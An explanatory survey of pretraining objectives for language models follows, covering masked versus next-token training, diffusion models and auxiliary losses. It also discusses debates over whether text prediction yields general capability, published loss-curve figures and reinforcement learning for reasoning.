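Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, the paper that introduced Google's T5, varied the network and the training task separately. T5 treats every task as text in, text out, so that even an entailment label is a word the model writes. Its masked prediction replaces each run of hidden tokens with a marker, and the decoder writes out the missing runs in order. These are some of the scores after fine-tuning, where SuperGLUE is a harder successor to GLUE:

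| Network | Pretraining task | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | Masked | 83.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 |
| Encoder and decoder | Next-token | 79.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 |
| Decoder, input visible in both directions | Masked | 81.8 | 78.9 | 68.1 |
| Decoder, input visible in both directions | Next-token | 79.7 | 76.9 | 64.9 |
| Decoder, causal mask throughout | Masked | 74.7 | 61.1 | 55.0 |
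| Decoder, causal mask throughout | Next-token | 73.8 | 53.8 | 56.5 |

Masked prediction usually gave better results in Raffel and colleagues' experiments. They concluded that it always did, but the last two rows contain an exception on SuperGLUE, and their translation scores contain a few more. The attention mask had a larger effect than the training task. Letting the decoder trained on next-token prediction attend to its whole input in both directions raised its SQuAD score by 23 points without changing the number of parameters. Changing the training task while keeping the causal mask raised it by 7.

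Those models were all fine-tuned on each task. Wang and colleagues asked which design works best on tasks the model has not trained on. They compared decoders with 4.8 billion parameters to encoder-decoders with 11 billion, which take about the same compute to run. Each model trained on 168 billion tokens. Straight after pretraining, the ordinary GPT design did best, averaging 44.2% on a set of about 30 tasks, compared with 39.9% for an encoder-decoder trained to continue text and 32.9% for guessing. The prompts favoured it somewhat, since they came from the GPT-3 paper and had been tuned for that model.

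The researchers then fine-tuned every model on 13 billion tokens of mixed tasks written as prompts. This reversed the order, and the encoder-decoder with masked pretraining now did best. A decoder that combined masked pretraining with a causal mask was among the worst, so masked pretraining was not enough by itself.

This second result may not favour masked pretraining for today's assistants, even though nearly all of them have some such fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues used the T0 collection, the kind of public dataset that had served OpenAI's customers poorly when Ouyang and colleagues tried it on GPT-3. Wang and colleagues also warned that the winning model might not suit open-ended writing, at which the GPT design excels.

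A developer can train one model with both objectives. Wang and colleagues took a finished next-token model, removed the causal mask from its input and continued training it with masked prediction. The adapted model reached a given masked-prediction loss with 3.3 times fewer tokens than a new model needed. After multitask fine-tuning, it also beat a model trained on the same number of tokens with next-token prediction alone.

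### Encoders since 2025

Two groups returned to the question in July 2025 with modern encoders, and they seem to disagree. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. Every model had attention in both directions during fine-tuning, even if it had trained with a causal mask. At 610 million parameters, the average scores were:

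| Pretraining | Classification | Labelling names | Finding answers | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, 42,000 steps | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |
| Masked, 42,000 steps | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
| Next-token for 10,000 steps, then masked for 32,000 | 87.9 | 93.1 | 67.8 | 79.9 |

The next-token model learned faster at first, scoring 47.8 on search after 2,000 steps, compared with 30.6 for the masked model. Masked training later overtook it on every task except labelling names. Doing a quarter of the training with next-token prediction and the rest with masking gave the best scores, though the lead on search is within the margin of error. The gap in finding answers looks larger than it is because the next-token model failed almost completely on one of the three datasets. On SQuAD alone, it scored 69.4, compared with 77.8 for the masked model.

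Weller and colleagues built Ettin, a family of paired encoders and decoders with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair have the same shape and were trained on the same data, up to 2 trillion tokens. They differ only in the attention mask and the training task. The encoders did better at classification and search, often even against larger decoders. On MNLI, for example, the 150-million-parameter encoder scored 89.2 and the 400-million-parameter decoder scored 88.2. The decoders did better on average at tasks that involve generating text.

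The researchers then trained each model on the other's task for 50 billion tokens. At 400 million parameters, the converted decoder scored 41.4 on a search test, still behind the encoder's 42.2. Converting an encoder into a decoder worked less well. At 1 billion parameters, the converted encoder solved 18.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the original decoder solved 32.0%.

Weller and colleagues suggest that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues saw a benefit from starting with next-token prediction only because they used little data, and models learn faster from that task when data is limited. The length of the second phase may explain the difference equally well. Ettin's conversion added only about 2.5% to the original training. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues converted a finished next-token model with a similarly short phase of 2,000 steps, it also scored lower on classification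 than a model trained with masking throughout (85.4 against 87.1). After 22,000 steps, it scored higher (88.4 against 87.5). On this evidence, next-token pretraining is a good start for an encoder if enough masked training follows.

### Diffusion models replace next-token prediction

The main current rival, the masked diffusion language model, turns BERT's task into a way of writing. The best-known example is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Shen Nie and colleagues introduced in February 2025. BERT always hides 15% of the tokens. LLaDA's training draws a new masking rate r between 0 and 1 for each text, hides each token with probability r, and divides the loss by r:

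diffusion loss = −(1/r) × Σ log P(tᵢ | visible tokens), summed over the hidden positions

Averaged over all masking rates, this loss is an upper bound on the negative log probability of the whole text. Lowering it therefore trains a true generative model, whereas lowering BERT's loss does not. LLaDA generates text by starting with a row of mask tokens and predicting all of them at once. It keeps the most probable predictions, masks the rest again and repeats. It can fill in several tokens per step, in any order, but its attention runs in both directions, so it cannot simply reuse stored computation from earlier steps as GPT models do.

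Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens and found it broadly comparable to Llama 3 8B, a next-token model from Meta. Its successor, LLaDA 2.0, reached 100 billion parameters in late 2025, but its developers started from existing next-token models, so diffusion replaced next-token prediction only in the later part of training.

Diffusion has a clearer advantage when text is scarce. In 2025, Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues compared the two methods by training models on many passes over small corpora. Next-token models did better with little compute, but they gained much less from repeated text after about four passes. Diffusion models kept improving for around a hundred passes and ended with a lower loss. A likely reason is that each pass hides different tokens, so a diffusion model has new predictions to make, while a next-token model makes the same ones every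 time. The gain requires far more computation per token of text, and the experiments used models much smaller than commercial ones.

### Other methods add to the next-token loss

Multi-token prediction keeps the next-token loss and adds a term for each of several later tokens. With K for the number of tokens predicted ahead:

total loss = loss for the next token + Σ loss for the k-th token ahead, for k = 2 to K

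The extra terms push the network to prepare for later tokens. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the added layers are removed after training and the model writes one token at a time as usual. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle, 2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3, a large model, was trained with a variant of the method, but that the method helps small models less.

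Zhong and colleagues also found that training a model to predict more than one step ahead can teach it steps that don't exist. They trained a tiny model on two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. With next-token prediction, it learned only the steps it had seen. Because C and D both lead to E, training it to predict two steps ahead as well strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurs in the routes. Adding a loss that ties the predictions to the network's own later states reduced such errors. The experiments covered only artificial graphs and taxi routes in Manhattan, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary language.

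Next implicit token prediction, from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NITP*, adds a target inside the network. Many different final-layer vectors can give the same token probabilities, and the researchers found that ordinary training lets these vectors crowd into a narrow range of directions. Their extra term compares the final-layer vector h at one position with z, the vector that an early layer of the same network computes for the next token:

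total loss = next-token loss + λ × (1 − cos(f(h), z))

Here f is a small added network, λ is a weight, and the cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. An early layer has already taken in some context, so z for the word "bank" differs between a river bank and a savings bank. Like Yann LeCun's proposed alternative to language models, NITP predicts representations, but it still predicts the token too. On a 9-billion-parameter model, it raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, by 5.7 percentage points. It took about 2% more compute to train the model and no extra compute to use it.

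Peng and colleagues replace next-token prediction only in the first phase of training. In that phase, their method averages the input vectors of several neighbouring tokens into one and trains the network to predict which tokens appear in the next group, regardless of order. The model produces nonsense at this stage, so ordinary next-token training follows. A 10-billion-parameter model trained this way took 4,768 GPU-hours to reach a slightly lower loss than a conventional one reached in 12,311.

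It also trained on 2 trillion tokens, compared with 1.05 trillion for the conventional model. When Peng and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on the same 105 billion tokens, the conventional one reached a lower loss (2.640 against 2.676) but took 2.5 times as much computing time. Their method therefore helps when text is plentiful and compute is scarce, the opposite of the conditions that favor diffusion.

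## Is predicting text enough for general capability?

Researchers disagree about how much of an AI system's ability can come from predicting text. Some think prediction alone would produce general capability if a model did it well enough. Others think it is a good starting point but that models also need further training, and critics think it is the wrong place to start.

Raschka sees pretraining as the foundation. It gives a model knowledge, post-training gives the model access to that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives prediction more of the credit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he describes most other methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus.

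### What can text teach?

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, made the best-known case for prediction in 2023. He argued that to predict text well, a network has to model whatever produced the text, including the writers and the world they describe. For example, predicting the culprit's name at the end of a detective novel requires working out what the clues mean.

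This argument is about what excellent prediction would require. Like the GPT-2 paper's argument about the global minimum, it doesn't show that training achieves such prediction. By November 2025, Sutskever was more reserved, saying that models generalise dramatically worse than people and that scale alone would not transform them.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which they defined as the relation between words and what speakers use them to convey. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps the cable between two people stranded on separate islands and learns to imitate one of them. When the other asks how to make a weapon from sticks to fend off an attacking bear, the octopus does not know what the words refer to. Bender and Alex Hanna restated the criticism for chatbots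 in *The AI Con* (2025). But the original argument applies only to training on pure text. Bender and Koller allowed that even program code could convey some meaning if it came with tests of what the code should do, and today's assistants also learn from images, human ratings and the results of running code.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objected in a 2025 interview that a language model has no goal. He argued that predicting the next token doesn't count as one because the prediction changes nothing in the world. In his view, a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what happens when it acts. Sutton and David Silver proposed in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that future systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions.

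Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, wants systems to learn a world model, which predicts how a situation will develop and lets the system compare possible actions. His preferred design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract representation of missing information rather than every word or pixel. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) tested which training method makes a text network's groupings most similar to an image network's. Their JEPA, trained on pairs of descriptions of the same scene, needed 21.6 million training samples to reach about the same agreement as next-token prediction did with 900 million. A JEPA with 109 million parameters also scored higher (0.184) than a language model with 72 billion (0.154).

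That is strong evidence that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn this kind of representation. But agreement with an image network does not show general capability, and the JEPA encoder does not generate text. Balestriero and LeCun had to connect their image encoders to a language model to produce captions.

### Do small errors add up?

LeCun has also argued that models that write one token at a time must drift away from correct answers. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, the probability that all n tokens are right is:

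P(all right) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has an independent 1% chance of error on each token, it gets 100 tokens all correct with probability 0.37, and 200 tokens with probability 0.13. It would write a 5,000-token proof without error about once in 10²² attempts.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never repairs one, but a model that detects a wrong step can go back and try another. It also counts any departure from a single correct text as a failure, though most answers can take many forms. Models now produce long mathematical arguments, so their rate of unrepaired errors must be far below 1% per token. A 50% chance of producing 5,000 tokens without an unrepaired error requires a rate of about 0.014%.

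Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that the objection concerns only the writing stage. A model might have learned a good plan but fail to carry it out, and software that checks each step could then correct it. They ask whether training can fail to teach the plan at all.

### The path-star task

Their test uses a graph in which several paths, or arms, lead away from one starting point. The model receives the start, a goal at the end of one arm and a shuffled list of the links, and has to write the path from start to goal. For example, if the arms are 4→7→1→5 and 4→9→6→2 and the goal is 2, the answer is 4, 9, 6, 2.

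There is an easy solution. Only one link leads into each point, so the model can trace the path back from 2 to 4 and then reverse it. But ordinary training gives the model the correct earlier tokens at every position, a practice called teacher forcing, and this makes most of the answer easier still:

| Answer so far | Next token | What the model needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | Work out which arm leads to 2 |
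| 4, 9 | 6 | Find the link that starts at 9 |
| 4, 9, 6 | 2 | Find the link that starts at 6 |

A model can learn the simple lookup and guess the first step. With two arms, its losses are ln 2, 0 and 0. They average 0.231, a perplexity of 1.26, but the model reaches the goal only half the time. With d arms, it succeeds with probability 1/d. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer. Both a transformer and Mamba, a different type of network, failed in this way on new graphs of the kind they had trained on.

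Once the network has learned the lookup, only the first step still carries information about planning. Frydenlund's *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes the shortcut as absorbing the rest of the supervision. The network must then learn the whole backward search from one token per example, with no credit for a partly correct search. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that more data does not help. It attributes the failure to optimisation under the next-token objective, since a transformer can learn the solution when the objective changes slightly.

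Several changes remove the shortcut:

- Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models to write the path backwards from the goal, which makes every step a lookup.
- They also replaced the answer tokens in the input with blanks, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the question. This worked in some settings, but *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that it was inconsistent.
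- Multi-token prediction helps on some graphs. On one with five arms of length five, *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) found that it failed, while training a model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear gave perfect accuracy.
- *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) keeps the ordinary objective and inserts information about later goals into the training text.

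The task is a counterexample to the idea that next-token training can learn anything a transformer can represent. It is less clear how far this applies to language models, because the task's training answers leave out the intermediate reasoning. A model that first writes out the backward search can then find the difficult first step with another lookup. But ordinary text often leaves out such reasoning too, so a model may need other training to learn to write it.

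### Do predictors model what lies behind the data?

Sutskever's argument implies that a good predictor should contain some model of the process that generated its data. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) with Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. They trained a small GPT on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The trained model, Othello-GPT, made an illegal move about 0.01% of the time.

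The researchers then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the contents of each square from the network's internal vectors. The best probes were wrong on only 1.7% of squares. A probe could find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also altered the vectors to represent a different board. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, which is good evidence that the network used the representation to predict moves.

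Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reported a less favourable result with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. Their transformer predicted orbits accurately. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, reasoning that it should learn to do so easily if it had learned Newton's mechanics. The forces it predicted implied a nonsensical law of gravitation, which changed with the sample of data. They concluded that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb.

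Li and colleagues looked for information that the network uses in its original task, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether such information carries over to a new task. Vafa and colleagues also found that Othello models tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. The training task explains this well, because a model that only has to predict the next move doesn't need to tell such boards apart. An earlier study by Vafa and colleagues, which Zhong and colleagues summarise, found something similar with taxi routes in Manhattan. The model predicted the next turn almost perfectly but had no coherent street map, and small disruptions made its routes fail.

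The failure with orbits persisted in a GPT-2-sized transformer trained on 20 billion tokens, but it may not be inherent to prediction. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces it to the design of the experiment. When the network predicted continuous positions and could attend only to the most recent ones, it developed representations of Newtonian forces. Good prediction can therefore produce a model of the underlying process, but it doesn't guarantee one.

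### What do OpenAI's loss figures show?

Small experiments cannot show how much better prediction improves a frontier model. In November 2026 Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, and proposed the measure as a basis for shared limits on AI development. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The exponential of the negative loss gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the actual next token:

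| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing major mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |

These small differences multiply with each token, so over 100 tokens, the model with a loss of 0.76 gives the actual text a probability about 3 million times as high as GPT-4 does. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability per token reaches about 50%.

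In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, which measures AI capabilities, and fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, the step from GPT-4 to the model with a loss of 0.76 would have taken almost seven years. Other fits give a speed-up of four to ten times.

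The size of this acceleration is uncertain. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility that OpenAI did not correct for a new tokeniser introduced with GPT-4o. A tokeniser with a larger vocabulary usually splits a text into fewer tokens, each harder to predict. If the total loss on a text is 900, the average loss per token is 0.90 over 1,000 tokens but 1.00 over 900. An uncorrected change could therefore have hidden progress after GPT-4, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokeniser changed again.

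OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small, and the steep line rests on only a few of the 13 models. The test data come from OpenAI's own code, and recent models have trained with more emphasis on coding. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured openly available models on code, web pages and other text, and found that the three measures correlated strongly, which offers some reassurance about the choice of code.

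Anthropic's figures, published in December, also suggest that loss fell faster in 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the release, gives losses of 0.279 for three successive Claude Sonnet models in 2024 and early 2025, 0.250 for a model from April 2026 and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. The two companies used different test data, so their absolute losses are not comparable. METR finds the change less clear at Anthropic, partly because Anthropic's loss had been falling more steadily before 2026.

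A faster fall may partly reflect catching up rather than a lasting change in the pace of research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated improvements at once.

### How much can models improve at the same loss?

Log-perplexity measures the base model, so it misses whatever post-training adds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, made this objection to Pachocki's proposal. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. These are the figures that 机器之心 reports from the comparison:

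| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The score also rose from 130 to 140.5 across the three Claude Sonnet models with equal losses. Post-training with human feedback had barely changed GPT-4's exam scores, so the kind of post-training matters a lot.

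Prediction still counted for something, since GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o. Ivanov tried to separate the two contributions across 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The regression has this form:

capability = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

Newer models improved by an estimated 6.9 points a year at the same loss (the coefficient c), while the best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. On this estimate, about half of recent progress would continue without better base models.

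The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores, but it describes models whose developers could improve pretraining and post-training together. If they had to stop improving pretraining, they might put more effort into post-training or run out of gains from it. Ivanov thinks the result may not apply to the leading closed models.

The timing of progress also suggests that post-training matters. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss fell sharply in 2026, but the capability indices show no matching break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from three METR researchers that could explain this mismatch. They suggest that models also differ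 in how well they use many output tokens, and that the balance between this skill and prediction has shifted over time. METR published the hypothesis as a preliminary note.

### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

To train a model to reason, developers give it problems with answers that software can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the software gives a reward of 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. A common method, GRPO, then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

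advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct attempts each get an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts and lowers it for every token in the failed ones. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that this kind of reinforcement learning, without any worked solutions to imitate, could raise its base model's first-attempt accuracy on a US mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

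The method also needs a model that can already solve some problems. If every attempt at a problem fails, the formula gives each one an advantage of 0, and the model learns nothing from that problem. A pretrained network sometimes writes a correct solution, whereas one with random weights almost never would.

Yang Yue and colleagues asked in 2025 whether this training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They gave the base model and its trained version many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. With probability p of success on each of k attempts, the chance is:

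P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher when given one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when both had many. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. With 256 attempts at each problem, it has a 99.4% chance of solving each. If training increases one success rate to 90% but lowers the other to zero, the average first-attempt score rises from 2% to 45%, but the trained model can solve only one of the problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly made models better at finding solutions that the base model could already reach.

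Other researchers disputed this. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a base model can guess a numerical answer after faulty reasoning. When they counted only attempts with correct reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems on which the base model failed at every attempt. Later that year, Charlie Zhang and colleagues found in controlled experiments that reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities when the problems were slightly beyond what it could already do.

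These results are easier to reconcile if training proceeds in steps. A base model that solves a problem once in a million attempts has only about a 0.03% chance of solving it in 256 attempts, so the ability is of no practical use. Reinforcement learning would rarely find such a solution directly. But practice on easier problems can raise the probability of the steps the solution requires, until the model begins to succeed and the reward can reinforce the whole solution.
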